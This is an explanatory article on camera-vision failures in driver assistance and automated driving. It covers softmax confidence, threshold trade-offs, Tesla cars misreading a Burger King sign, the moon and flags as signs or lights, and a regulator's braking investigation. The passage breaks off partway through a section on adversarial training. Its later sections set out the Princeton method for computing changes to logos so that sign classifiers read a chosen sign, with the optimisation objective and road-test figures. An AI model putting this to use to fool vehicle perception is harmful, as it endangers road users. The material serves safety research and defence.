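# Edge-case failures of camera vision in automated driving: look-alike images and unexpected objects

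## What does a driving camera recognise, and what is an edge case?

Cars with driver assistance or automated driving carry cameras, and software uses the images to work out where the lanes run, which vehicles and people are near, and what the signs and traffic lights require. To train this software, engineers collect labelled images and adjust a neural network, a program with millions of tunable numbers, until its answers match the labels. Such networks do well on images that resemble the training examples, but on other images they can detect an object that isn't there or miss a real one. For example, they may report a road sign where there is only a restaurant logo, or miss a mattress on the motorway because the training examples contained nothing like it.

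An edge case is a rare situation or object, relevant to safe driving, that a system's design or training did not cover well. (Some papers say "corner case", and some sort such cases into formal levels.) An object can be common on the road and still be rare in a system's training data. For example, a burger chain's logo is a common sight on main roads, but it is rare in the training data of a sign classifier, whose examples all show signs. Edge cases are therefore specific to a system, and one can stop being an edge case when the developer adds it to the training set.

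How much an error matters depends on whether a human is supervising. With driver assistance, a human must supervise and stays responsible, so an attentive driver can ignore a false speed limit or brake for an obstacle that the software missed. Even with supervision, if the car brakes hard for a sign that does not exist, the car behind may hit it before the driver has reacted. With automated driving, the system does the whole driving task within set conditions, such as certain streets or certain weather, and cannot count on a human to catch each mistake. Waymo's robotaxis work this way, and *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) reports more than 170 million miles without a human driver through December 2025.

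### From camera frame to brake

In the traditional design, separate programs handle perception (what is around the car), prediction (where other road users will go next), planning (which path and speed to take) and control (how far to turn the wheel and press the brake). Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call this a modular pipeline in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. Sign recognition is part of perception and has steps of its own.

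*DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) uses a small sign-recognition pipeline in which these steps are easy to follow. A detector smooths the video frame, keeps only the edges and searches them for circles. It then crops each circular patch and resizes it to the classifier's input format. The classifier, a neural network trained on traffic signs, computes a confidence for each type of sign it was trained on. If the highest confidence is above a threshold, the pipeline reports that sign; otherwise it discards the patch as a false alarm. Newer detectors learn what to look for instead of following a geometric rule, and many find and classify signs in a single network. They mostly keep the sequence of candidate, score and threshold, along with its weakness that anything round and sign-like enough reaches the classifier.

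The software then tracks detections across frames and may require a sign to appear in several of them before acting on it. This removes errors that flicker in and out, but it slightly delays the response. At 90 km/h, a car travels about four metres while waiting for five frames from a camera that takes 30 a second. Tracking is unlikely to filter out a logo on a pole, because the logo looks much the same from frame to frame, as a real sign does.

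Other sources can support or contradict the camera's reading. A stored map may list a stop sign at the junction, although roadworks can make the map wrong overnight. Radar measures distance and speed with radio waves, and lidar measures shape and distance with laser pulses. Both give good evidence that something solid is ahead, but much less information about what is printed on it.

Companies disagree about whether cameras need help from other sensors. Waymo's Daniel Rosenband argued for extra sensors in a Hot Chips conference talk, covered in ASCII.jp's Japanese article *Teslaの「カメラ単体」を否定する理由 Waymoが明かした自動運転の壁と自社製プロセッサー* (2026). He said that a camera-only system gets good results early but struggles later, when the developer tries to go from 99.9% to 99.99%. Lidar and radar have drawbacks too, since they add weight, wiring and parts that can break. Rosenband's argument is plausible, but Waymo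 has an interest in making it because the company has already chosen to accept those drawbacks.

Planning takes all this as its input. Suppose perception classifies an object forty metres ahead as a stop sign. The planner reduces the target speed to zero at the stop line, and control applies the brakes. In a strictly modular system, no later stage processes the pixels again, so if the "sign" was a logo, the car stops on an open road even though the planner worked correctly.

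### What end-to-end models change

End-to-end systems train all their stages together to produce the final driving behaviour. In the earliest versions, a network mapped camera images directly to steering commands. Current systems are rarely that simple. Guan and colleagues note that many influential ones keep internal structure, such as object representations and maps of occupied space, but still count as end-to-end because training links these parts to the driving plan.

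Companies structure their driving software differently. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI software, contrasts the company's end-to-end network with rival systems that separate perception, planning and control, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model with two parts. The fast part fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time. The slow part is a vision-language model, a network that handles images and text together, which Waymo (2026) uses to reason deliberately about complicated and unusual scenes. The model is split because some situations need a quick response. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-CEO Dmitri Dolgov gives the example of an object that appears from behind a parked car,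 where "milliseconds really matter". Waymo's model still produces explicit objects and road layout, which the company uses to check safety while the car drives.

Nvidia keeps more of the old chain. Its Alpamayo model interprets a scene, recommends an action and explains its reasoning. In the car, a classical stack and a reasoning stack each propose a trajectory, and an arbitration layer picks one, according to a sponsored Japanese event report (日経ビジネス電子版 Special's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート AI技術の開発から社会実装 サプライチェーンの変化まで*). The Swedish truck company Einride will first run Alpamayo in "shadow mode", where the model makes decisions but does not control the vehicle, according to CNA's *Einride expands Nvidia partnership to deploy AI reasoning model for self-driving trucks*.

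A model that takes in the whole scene could use the car park, the drive-through lane and the absence of a junction to recognise that a burger logo is not a stop sign. But it may never produce an explicit output such as "stop sign, confidence 0.63", which would leave engineers with no score to compare with a threshold and no obvious module to repair after the car brakes unnecessarily. Unfamiliar input also remains a problem. Guan and colleagues describe how a system trained to imitate human drivers can drift away from what those drivers did, enter situations that are rare in its training data, and make errors that compound.

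### Why a classifier finds a sign in a burger logo

A closed-set classifier must choose among a fixed list of classes, whatever image it receives. The usual final step, called softmax, makes this explicit. The network first computes a raw score for each class. Softmax raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them:

confidence of class i = exp(score of i) / sum of exp(score) over all classes

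A classifier with only three classes, stop, no entry and yield, might compute scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5 for an image. It converts these to confidences by taking the exponential of each score, about 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65, and dividing each by their sum, about 11.76. This gives about 0.63 for stop, 0.23 for no entry and 0.14 for yield. The calculation has no term for "none of these", so if the image was a burger logo, the classifier would still label it a stop sign with a confidence of 0.63.

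Softmax also discards useful information, because it uses only the differences between scores. Subtracting ten from each score, to get −8.0, −9.0 and −9.5, leaves the three confidences unchanged, even if such low scores meant that the image had hardly anything in common with any sign. Widening the gaps raises the top confidence, so tripling the original scores brings stop to about 0.94. That figure means that stop scored well above the other two, not that there is a 94% chance of a stop sign in the street.

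In *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, Gao, Wen and Machida (2025) also require their classifiers' class probabilities to sum to one, and they caution that a high probability does not always indicate a correct answer. Sitawarin and colleagues treat it as a security risk that a network trained only on signs returns a result for any image, even though it can be reliable only on signs.

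The obvious fix is to add a class for "not a sign". This helps with the kinds of non-sign that the developer thought to include, but a logo unlike any of them can still score higher as a stop sign than as "not a sign". Some detectors score each class separately, so all the scores can be low. These detectors don't have to pick a class for every image, but a strange image can still score high for one.

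### Two ways to be wrong

A false positive is a report of something that is not there, and a false negative is a failure to report something that is. The confidence threshold trades one for the other. Suppose that a car passes three real stop signs and one burger logo, with these results:

| What the image region contains | Confidence for "stop" | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
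| Stop sign in daylight | 0.97 | reported | reported |
| Stop sign at dusk | 0.81 | reported | reported |
| Burger logo | 0.63 | discarded | reported (false positive) |
| Stop sign half behind a branch | 0.55 | discarded (false negative) | reported |

With a threshold of 0.7, the car drives through a junction where it should have stopped. At 0.5, it brakes for the restaurant logo, and a following driver who sees no reason to stop may run into it. No threshold classifies all four correctly, because the logo scores higher than the half-hidden sign. The same problem arises with obstacles, where a low threshold causes emergency braking for a drifting plastic bag and a high one lets the car hit a loose tyre.

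Three measures summarise such results. Precision is the share of reports that are correct, which is 2 out of 2 at the higher threshold and 3 out of 4 at the lower one. Recall is the share of real signs that the system reports, which is 2 out of 3 at the higher threshold and 3 out of 3 at the lower one. Average precision combines the precision at every level of recall, as the threshold falls, into one number between 0 and 1 (about 0.92 in this example).

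All three count every error equally, though some errors are more dangerous on the road than others. Gao and colleagues compare two confusions from their experiments. Reading a speed limit of 20 as 70 might make a car accelerate far beyond what is safe, whereas mistaking a school crossing for a cycle crossing still leaves a warning in place. They rate each error by multiplying its probability by its severity, which seems a better guide to danger than accuracy alone, though somebody has to assign the severities.

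### How well does software read ordinary signs?

*Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (Zhao, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest recent measurement of baseline performance. It merges public datasets and other internet sources from around the world into a collection called TS-1M, which has 1,267,558 images in 454 sign categories. Roughly 293,000 of the images are rotated, brightened or blurred copies of the rest. The researchers kept each original and its copies together in either the training or the test data, so that no model could score by recognising a near-copy of a training image.

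They trained 19 models on the collection and tested them on 233,611 images. The table shows three of them. ResNet50, the baseline, is a long-established image network, ConvNeXt is a newer related network, and CLIP first learned to match images with text. Rare signs belong to categories with fewer than 40 test images, and small signs measure less than 30 by 30 pixels, as a distant sign does. For the last column, they retrained each model ten times, each time leaving out one dataset and, if that dataset came from a single region, all other images from that region.

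| Share of correct answers | All signs | Rare signs | Small signs | Left-out datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92.6% | 83.8% | 87.7% | 89.0% |
| ConvNeXt | 94.3% | 87.8% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 92.9% | 93.1% | 93.5% |

These are good results for 454 categories, many of which differ by a digit or the direction of an arrow, but CLIP still makes about 10,900 errors on the test set. Accuracy also drops on rare signs, and ResNet50 gets about one in six of them wrong. This is a mild form of the edge-case problem, since these signs still belong to known classes. CLIP's lead on left-out regions calls for some caution, because the researchers excluded those regions only from their own training, and CLIP had already been trained on a large body of other images. Zhao and colleagues do not attribute the lead solely to the link between images and text.

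LLaVA, a larger vision-language model, scored highest in the study, at 97.0%, after training with written descriptions of each sign's setting and rules. In the speed test, it processed 8 images a second on a powerful graphics card, compared with 294 for CLIP and 434 for ResNet50.

General models that haven't been trained on signs do badly on this test. Given only the category names, CLIP picked the right one 6.6% of the time. Looking signs up in a database may be a better way to avoid retraining. *SignRAG* (2025) describes a system that retrieves likely matches and then generates an answer. On 181 real regulatory signs from a vehicle's camera, its first match was right 63.4% of the time and its final answer 82.5%, averaged over five runs. That test covered only 20 sign types, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly, but the gap to the trained models is large.

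None of the TS-1M scores cover detection, the first half of the chain. Every test image is a crop around a sign, so the scores do not measure how often a detector misses a sign or proposes a logo as one. CLIP, as used in the study, matches each image to the closest of 454 category texts, so it would assign a sign category to a burger logo too. In the study's road trial, a test vehicle with cameras and lidar drove about 1.4 km of university roads and placed 34 signs on a three-dimensional map, with a category and a generated traffic rule for each. The trial demonstrates that the parts work together, but the paper gives no accuracy and no count of missed signs.

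### Look-alikes, altered images, depictions and unknown objects

Four different situations lie outside such a benchmark, and they call for different remedies.

An unaltered look-alike is an everyday image or object that a vision system mistakes for a sign, signal or road user, without anyone intending the error. ASCII.jp describes an example from Rosenband's talk in which what appears to be a red balloon, floating in front of a traffic light, is mistaken for a red light. More training examples and context can help, but there are too many round red objects to include them all in training.

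A deliberately altered image contains a change that somebody has computed to push the classifier towards a wrong answer. The change can be made to a real sign or, as in the experiments of Sitawarin and colleagues, to an ordinary logo that people still see as a logo. Such images may be far rarer on the road than balloons, but their makers can search for weaknesses that a defence has overlooked. A low error rate on ordinary images is therefore weak evidence that the classifier will handle altered ones correctly.

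It is harder to call a classifier mistaken when it responds to a picture of an object. If an advertisement shows a stop sign, or the back of a bus carries a life-size photograph of a pedestrian, a classifier that reports "stop sign" or "person" has described the picture correctly. The system errs when it treats the picture as part of the traffic. Better classification alone cannot correct this error; the system needs information about depth or position, or some understanding of the scene.

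Unknown objects cause the opposite failure. They are real and may be dangerous, but their class is missing from the training list. The detector may propose no region for the object, so the planner receives an empty road. Or the classifier may assign the object to the nearest known class, so the planner predicts that a fallen wardrobe will move like a van. Researchers try to catch both outcomes with anomaly scores, which should rise when the input is unfamiliar. A car can also avoid an obstacle without classifying it if a sensor detects that the space is occupied.

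## Which everyday images have been mistaken for road signs and signals?

In 2020, a Tesla slowed down on an open road for a Burger King sign, and the restaurant chain turned the owner's video into an advertisement. The sign was an ordinary one outside a restaurant, unlike the altered logos that Sitawarin and colleagues used in their experiments.

### The Burger King sign

On 24 April 2020, Tesla released a beta feature called Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control. According to the release notes, reproduced in Not Tesla App's *Update 2020.12.6* (2020), the feature worked while cruise control or automatic steering was on and slowed the car for every traffic light it detected, even one that was green or switched off. The car then stopped at the line unless the driver pressed the accelerator or pulled a stalk to confirm it was safe to continue. Tesla told owners that the feature would be "conservative"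 and would slow the car often at first.

The same update added traffic lights and stop signs to the road view on the car's display. Tesla cautioned that these images would not stop the car, so a stop sign on the screen does not prove that the car was about to brake.

A Tesla Model 3 owner filmed his car slowing down as it came over a hill towards a Burger King. The driver reads out the car's message, "Stopping for traffic control", and says that the car keeps treating the restaurant sign as a stop sign, according to Fox News (2020). Business Insider's *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon* (2021) adds that the car was on a 40 mph (64 km/h) road and carried on after it began to slow. The article says the software corrected itself, although pressing the accelerator would have had the same effect. Tesla fixed the error in a later update, Business Insider reports.

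The advertising agency Publicis Latvia learned in May 2020 that Tesla's Autopilot had mistaken a Burger King sign for a stop sign, according to its entry on the Cannes Lions advertising festival's website (2021). It made an advertisement from owners' footage and gave away Whoppers on 23 June. The terms, which Gizmodo Australia quotes, asked people to post a picture or video of their "smart car" outside a restaurant, but the car did not have to brake for the sign. Several Tesla owners posted pictures, but none reproduced the error, according to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs*. The agency estimated that more than ten million people read or heard about the campaign within a week. The Next Web's *Burger King is exposing a Tesla Autopilot bug* (2020) called the campaign irresponsible because it tempted drivers to use their phones at the wheel.

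The video is good evidence that one car, running an early version of the feature, slowed down where there was no stop sign, but it is weaker evidence of why. The message on the display did not specify a stop sign, and the feature also required up-to-date maps, so a wrong map entry at that spot could have contributed. The restaurant sign is still the most likely explanation. To confirm it, someone would have had to cover the sign and drive the same stretch again, and no report mentions such a test.

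Some retellings also exaggerate what happened. In Business Insider's description of the clip, the car only slows. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Burger King Logo for Stop Sign*, the car slowed down and stopped. The agency wrote that cars "would stop" near the restaurants.

### A billboard, a flag, a truck and the moon

Over the following year, Tesla owners posted several similar videos. The press reports call the software Autopilot (Tesla's driver-assistance system) or Full Self-Driving (its more expensive option) but give no version numbers.

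The clearest case of a car acting on such an error involved a billboard. In April 2021, Andy Weedman reported that his Tesla Model 3 kept braking hard on a stretch of road with no stop sign, and that he noticed the billboard only after a few drives. Jalopnik's *This Billboard That Confuses Tesla Autopilot Is A Good Reminder* describes the billboard as a reminder to stop for school buses, with a printed stop sign next to a picture of a police officer who would have been about 20 feet (6 metres) tall. Weedman then filmed the car with Autopilot on, slowing from 35 mph (56 km/h) to a full stop in the middle of the road, according to Futurism's *Tesla Keeps “Slamming on the Brakes” When It Sees Stop Sign* (2021). The reports describe the braking but not what the car's display showed. A random glitch is unlikely because the car braked at the same place on several drives.

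In a case from October 2020, a Reddit user filmed a Tesla Model 3 in front of two petrol station flags with the word "coop" in rounded red and orange letters. *Tesla Autopilot Confuses Red Text on a Flag for Stop Light* (Schrader, 2020) describes how the car's display showed traffic lights that flickered between red and yellow as the wind moved the flags. Interesting Engineering's *Tesla Autopilot Mistakes Red Letters on Flag for Red Traffic Lights* (2020) reports that the car was stationary, so the video shows a detection error but not whether the car would have braked.

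In June 2021, the display of another Model 3 showed a stream of traffic lights flying towards the car from the truck ahead, at about 80 mph (129 km/h). Jalopnik's *Tesla Autopilot Glitch* reports that the owner later posted a clip of the cause, a truck carrying three traffic lights. The lights were switched off, and the car never seemed to brake for them, according to Futurism's *Who put all these traffic lights in the middle of the road?* (2021).

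It's puzzling that the car did not brake, since Tesla designed the feature to slow for lights that are off. The owner may not have turned the feature on, or the car may have displayed the lights as faded. According to *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control* in Tesla's current owner's manual, the car does not slow for faded lights, which include some in adjacent lanes. The reports don't show whether either explanation is correct.

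In a video from 23 July 2021, Jordan Nelson's Tesla mistook a low, unusually yellow moon for a yellow traffic light as he drove on a motorway. A yellow light appeared on his display, seemed to come closer and pass, and then another appeared, according to Udayavani's *Tesla’s Autopilot feature mistakes moon for yellow traffic light* (2021). Nelson wrote that the car kept trying to slow down. However, SlashGear's *Tesla Autopilot System Thinks The Moon Is A Yellow Light* (2021) reports that the speed on the screen does not seem to change and that Nelson, when asked, described only a slight hesitation. Another owner replied with a video of the same error, and others have reported that their cars mistook the sun for a red light, according to Business Insider.

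### Likely causes

None of these reports includes an explanation from Tesla, so the causes can only be inferred from the images and from how such software usually works.

Colour and shape are the most obvious possible causes of these errors. Teslarati (2020) suggested that the shape of the Burger King logo probably caused the error in that case. The letters on the flags were round and red, and the moon was a yellow disc against a darkening sky.

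Distance makes such resemblances stronger. A stop sign far down the road covers only a few pixels, too few to make out the word "STOP", so the software has only a reddish patch to classify. The moon appears about half a degree wide, the same as a 30 cm traffic light lens seen from about 33 metres away. In a single frame, the two can be almost the same size and colour.

A real traffic light grows as the car approaches and then leaves the top of the image, whereas the moon stays the same size. The lights on Nelson's display kept approaching and passing, which suggests that the software placed the moon at a traffic light's distance, "passed" it, and then detected it again. The software probably judges distance partly by apparent size. This fits the error Stumpf (2022) reported in *Teslas Can Be Tricked Into Stopping Too Early by Bigger Stop Signs*, because an oversized sign looks closer than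 it is.

The billboard and truck errors need a different explanation. The software recognised the objects correctly but apparently lacked the context to tell that a sign pictured on a billboard, or a light on the back of a truck, does not control traffic.

Too few examples of such scenes in the training data may have contributed to all five errors. Max Little, a mathematician at the University of Birmingham and MIT, guessed that the truck scene was missing from Tesla's training data, Futurism reports. He also thought that recording more data would probably never be enough for full autonomy. Developers can add examples of each look-alike they discover, which may be how Tesla fixed the Burger King error. But Jalopnik pointed out that such a fix for the truck may last only until a different-looking truck with traffic lights comes along.

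Designers may also deliberately accept some false stops. A feature that slows for green lights unless the driver intervenes is clearly designed to risk unnecessary slowing rather than running a red light. Business Insider called it arguably safer for a Tesla to detect too many lights and signs than too few. This trade-off is reasonable for a new feature with an attentive driver, but less so on a fast road with another car close behind.

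Stricter rules about where a sign can be would cause other errors. Tesla North's *Video Shows Tesla Stopping for Hand-Held Stop Sign at Construction Site* (2020) describes a video that Fred Hassen posted four days after the feature's release, in which a Tesla slowed to a complete stop for a stop sign in a construction worker's hand. Software that accepted only signs on poles at known junctions would have ignored the billboard, but also the construction worker's sign. Jalopnik gave another example, a real stop sign that stands in front of a billboard and looks to the camera like part of the advertisement.

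### Owner videos and braking complaints

Nobody can calculate from these videos how often such errors happen, because a rate needs both a count of errors and a count of opportunities, such as the number of times Teslas drove past Burger King signs with the feature on. Owners post funny or alarming errors, and hardly anyone posts a video of a car driving past a restaurant normally. Software updates also mean that an error from April may no longer occur in June. The videos are more useful as test cases, since each one gives engineers a specific scene to reproduce.

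Complaints to a regulator are more systematic. In February 2022, the US road safety agency NHTSA opened an investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from the 2021 and 2022 model years. It closed the case on 29 June 2026. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists 25,900 reports, excluding duplicates, and no crashes. Drivers typically described a drop of 10–20 mph (16–32 km/h) within one to three seconds at motorway speed, with nothing in the lane ahead. They usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not come to a complete stop.

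Many complaints mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. NHTSA also found that some patterns in Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Braking for a shadow is a different error from braking for a logo, and NHTSA does not mention misread signs in its summary. Some of the reports may involve look-alikes, but the agency does not break them down by cause.

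The total works out to about 37 reports per 1,000 cars, but this is not a failure rate because it does not account for how far the cars drove with the system on. Publicity also affected the count. NHTSA noted that complaints coincided with a recall, the opening of the investigation and media coverage. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022, and reported incidents later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates probably explain part of this fall, but some owners may have stopped reporting. NHTSA closed the case because it saw little demonstrated danger to drivers, but said that closing it was not a finding that no defect exists.

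Unexpected braking has been more harmful in some other cars. For Honda's CR-V and Accord, NHTSA counted 1,294 complaints about automatic emergency braking, along with 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may be related. In January 2025 it opened another investigation, covering an estimated 295,125 Honda Insight and Passport vehicles, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). In July 2026, Honda offered new software for some Accords and CR-Vs because programming issues could cause unexpected deceleration, according to its *Product Update* (2026). Emergency braking responds to possible collisions rather than signs, so these cases are weak evidence about look-alikes, but they show that needless braking can have serious consequences.

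### Lorry stickers and wrong speed limits

Better data exists on speed limits, because cars from many manufacturers now display them. The EU has required intelligent speed assistance in every new car since 2024, according to Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*. Under rules published by the Council of the European Union, the system must inform the driver of the limit and either warn the driver or control the car's speed. It can determine the limit from road signs, signals from roadside infrastructure or electronic maps.

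Authorities and manufacturers warn about one common look-alike, the speed-limit plate or sticker on the back of some lorries. The limit applies to the lorry, but the plate can look very much like a road sign. Traficom, the Finnish transport agency, cautions that a car's camera may read it as one. Cars that link speed assistance to adaptive cruise control adjust their speed to the limit automatically, so a misread plate could slow them down.

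Honda mentions these stickers in a manual hosted by ManualsLib, along with signboards and structures that resemble a sign in colour or shape. Kia's *Limitations of Intelligent Speed Limit Assist* lists signs attached to other vehicles among the causes of error. Both companies also warn about real signs near a junction or exit, where the limit may apply to a different road.

Tracking across frames does not filter out such a plate, because it may stay in view for minutes while the car follows the lorry. A better clue is that the plate moves with the lorry, while a real sign is fixed and the car soon passes it.

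The closest thing to an error rate comes from Thatcham Research, a British organisation that tested speed assistance in three cars on real roads. The EU rules assess the share of the distance over which the system displays the correct limit. Thatcham also measured the share of limit changes that the system got right, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. That report and Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* give the results for the worst car, an MG, and the best, a BMW i5.

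| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by limit change |
|---|---|---|
| MG | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

The two measures differ because a car can pass several signs in a short distance. Suppose a 20 km route has ten limit changes, and the car displays the wrong limit for 600 metres after three of them. It displays the correct limit for 91% of the distance but responds correctly to only 70% of the changes. The second figure matters more to the driver, who needs the information most when the limit changes.

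Thatcham's published percentages don't separate missed signs, misread signs and errors from old maps, or identify look-alikes. All three cars also displayed limits that are not legal in the UK, including 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph. The low numbers could have come from signs at the entrance to a car park or other private land. The camera may have read those signs correctly, even though they did not apply to the road. This explanation is much less plausible for 100 mph.

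## How can a logo be altered so that a classifier reads a road sign?

In 2018, researchers at Princeton and Purdue universities showed how to deliberately cause errors like the Tesla's accidental misreading of the Burger King sign. They made small, computed changes to a logo until a classifier read it as a road sign of their choice. *Rogue Signs* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) outlined the method, and *DARTS* (Sitawarin and colleagues) tested it at greater length.

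Most earlier researchers altered an image from one of the classifier's classes, such as a photograph of a stop sign, until the classifier chose another class. The Princeton group started from images that were not signs. A closed-set classifier returns a sign for any image it receives, so an attacker can use roadside advertisements, logos and graffiti without touching the real signs. This is an appearing attack, which makes a system report a sign that is not there.

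### Searching for a change that survives the road

The attacker picks a starting image, such as a logo, and a target class, such as "stop". A program marks the logo's pixels and shrinks the image to the classifier's input size, 32 by 32 pixels. It then searches for a change to the marked pixels that makes the classifier choose the target. Finally, it enlarges this change to the logo's original size and adds it to the logo.

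The program calculates how the classifier's scores would change if each pixel became slightly lighter, darker or differently coloured, adjusts all the pixels slightly in the helpful direction, and repeats this many times. This is a white-box attack because it requires full knowledge of the classifier. Sitawarin and colleagues argue that assuming such knowledge is realistic because an attacker could buy or rent a car, query its classifier and train a close copy.

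A change that works on one exact image often fails once the camera moves. The program therefore tests each change on copies of the image with randomly varied viewing angle, brightness and size, and keeps adjusting the change until it works well on average across the copies. The Princeton group adapted this technique, called expectation over transformation, from earlier work on 3D-printed objects.

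In one comparison on altered real signs, Sitawarin and colleagues found that the attack worked much better when the search included random copies with varied angle and brightness. Without these copies, the altered signs fooled the classifier in 31.89% of cases as plain digital images, but in only 6.26% after random transformations. With them, the figures were 54.34% and 36.65%.

### What the program minimises

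The program looks for the change that gives the lowest value of this expression:

c × average of F(τ(x + M·δ)) over B random transformations τ + max(‖δ‖, L)

Here x is the starting image and δ (delta) is the change. M is the mask, a grid with a 1 for each logo pixel and a 0 for each background pixel. Multiplying M by δ, pixel by pixel, removes any change outside the logo. Without the mask, the program could also alter the sky behind the logo, which an attacker cannot repaint.

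F measures how far the target class is from winning:

F = max(highest raw score of any other class − raw score of the target, −K)

Suppose the target is "stop", and an unaltered logo gets a raw score of 1 for "stop" and 3 for "bicycles crossing", its highest-scoring class. F is then 2. If a change raises "stop" to 9 and leaves no other class above 2, F falls to −7 or lower. The softmax formula converts the raw scores into confidences. With 43 classes, a lead of 7 over every other class guarantees a confidence of at least 0.96, and a lead of 10 guarantees at least 0.998.

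K caps the reward for a large lead. Once "stop" leads by K in one view of the logo, widening that lead adds no reward, so the program has to improve the views where "stop" leads by less or is still behind. A higher K produces higher confidence, but usually also a more visible change to the logo.

The last term, max(‖δ‖, L), keeps the change inconspicuous. In these experiments, ‖δ‖ is the sum of the absolute changes to all 3,072 numbers in the image (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). The program minimises the whole expression, so it avoids changes that add to this sum but do little to fool the classifier. Reducing the sum below L does not lower the expression any further. This floor is there because printing and filming would wipe out a very faint pattern. The constant c sets how much fooling the classifier counts relative to keeping the change small.

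For the altered real signs, the average sum was 37.71. Spread evenly, that would change each number by about 1% of the full range, although some individual pixels changed far more. Sitawarin and colleagues say the changes to logos are generally hard to see because they blend in with the details of the design. They did not test this on people and list such user studies as future work.

The group also made "custom signs". Each starts as a blank orange, white or blue disc, with a mask shaped like a heart, a star or the words "Hello, World!", for example. The program fills the mask with whatever colours make the classifier identify the sign as the target, with no penalty for a large change. The pattern is easy to see, but it looks like graffiti or a badge rather than a traffic sign.

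### Results on screen and on the road

The main classifier was a small neural network trained on a German collection of 43 types of traffic sign, and it correctly classified 98.5% of unaltered validation images. For the digital test, the researchers altered seven well-known logos to match 20 randomly chosen target signs each, producing 140 altered logos. The network classified 85.71% of them as the intended sign, with an average confidence of 0.975. When the researchers applied ten random transformations to each altered logo to simulate different viewing conditions, the success rate was 65.07%.

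Altering logos fooled the classifier more often than altering real signs, which succeeded only 54.34% of the time in the digital test. This is probably because the classifier gives an unaltered real sign a very high score for its correct class, which the alteration has to overcome. A logo has no correct class, and often no class scores much higher than the others.

For the road test, the researchers printed two examples of each kind and mounted them on a pole. A car with a camera behind the windscreen approached from about 25 metres away at roughly 16 km/h, and the software processed every fifth frame. Among the processed frames in which the circle detector found something, the classifier read the altered logos as the intended sign in 52.50% and the custom signs in 96.51%, averaged over three runs.

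Those percentages come from few images. At 16 km/h, the car covers 25 metres in about 5.6 seconds, which gives at most 34 processed frames per run, compared with about 11 at 50 km/h. The researchers also chose examples that had done well in the simulation, so the results don't represent typical examples. They suspected that the logos did worse than the custom signs because one logo had a difficult target. The percentages also leave out any frame in which the detector found no circle, so they overstate how often the whole pipeline reported the false sign.

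The two papers differ slightly. In the shorter one, *Rogue Signs*, Sitawarin and colleagues report a 56.60% success rate for logos on the road. The paper's summary is easy to misread because it claims rates above 95% for the attack on innocuous signs, but the digital figure of 99.07% comes from altered traffic signs and the road figure of 95.24% from custom signs.

An attacker who does not know which classifier a car uses can try a transfer attack, which means making the image using one model and then trying it on another. Sitawarin and colleagues tried their images on a second network with a different structure.

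| Share read as the intended sign | Logos | Custom signs | Altered real signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road, original network (two examples) | 52.50% | 96.51% | 92.82% |
| Road, second network (best example only) | 32.73% | 97.71% | 96.68% |
| Digital, second network (all examples) | 14.28% | 3.33% | 7.14% |

The road figures for the second network are high, but they describe only the best example of each kind. Few of the digital examples transferred. For the custom signs, the figure was 3.33% for the full set and 97.71% for the best printed one. An attacker who can try many designs needs only one that works, but has to find out which one it is. The test also favoured the attacker because both networks had learned from the same training images.

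### Are unaltered logos harmless?

*Rogue Signs*, by Sitawarin and colleagues at Princeton, argues that ordinary logos do not cause trouble for sign recognition. In one example, the classifier labelled an unaltered logo "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, and the pipeline rejected it as a false alarm because the confidence was too low. After the computed change, the classifier read the same logo as a stop sign with a confidence of 1.0.

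They argued that this should hold for logos in general because the classifier's confidence is usually low and the label changes as the car moves. When they applied 100 random transformations to each logo, the classifier's label differed between versions. A system could therefore filter out logos by setting its confidence threshold close to 1 or by ignoring any object whose label keeps changing.

The road reports show that such filtering does not always happen. A production car slowed near an unaltered restaurant sign, and another repeatedly displayed the moon as a yellow traffic light. Nobody outside Tesla knows what confidence scores its software computed in those cases, but they were evidently high enough for a warning on the display.

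A threshold close to 1 would make the car miss many distant, dirty or half-hidden signs. The random transformations probably exaggerate how unstable the labels are, because consecutive frames look much alike when a real car approaches. Different labels can also call for the same response. The false traffic lights on the petrol station flags flickered between red and yellow, and a car should slow down for either.

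Even in the laboratory, confidence was sometimes high. Sitawarin and colleagues report that their plain coloured discs received high confidence before any alteration, though the label depended on the angle and brightness. *Better the Devil you Know* (Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2019), a follow-up by several of the same researchers, measured confidence on general image classifiers. In one comparison, unaltered images from outside the training classes received an average confidence of 0.53. But a network hardened against attacks gave unfamiliar photographs an average of about 0.74.

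The argument is right about what attackers need. An attacker wants the classifier to read a particular sign at a particular place on almost every approach, and an unaltered logo is too unreliable for that. The standard for road safety is much stricter, because many cars pass the same logo every day and a single misreading can cause hard braking.

### Why training on altered signs protects less against logos

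The standard defence is adversarial training, in which a developer adds altered images with their correct labels to the training data. Sitawarin and colleagues retrained their classifier this way, giving equal weight to ordinary and altered signs, and then attacked the new version. Retraining lowered the classifier's accuracy on ordinary signs from 98.50% to 96.37%.

| Digital success rate | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
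|---|---|---|
| Altered real signs | 54.34% | 2.53% |
| Altered logos | 85.71% | 11.42% |

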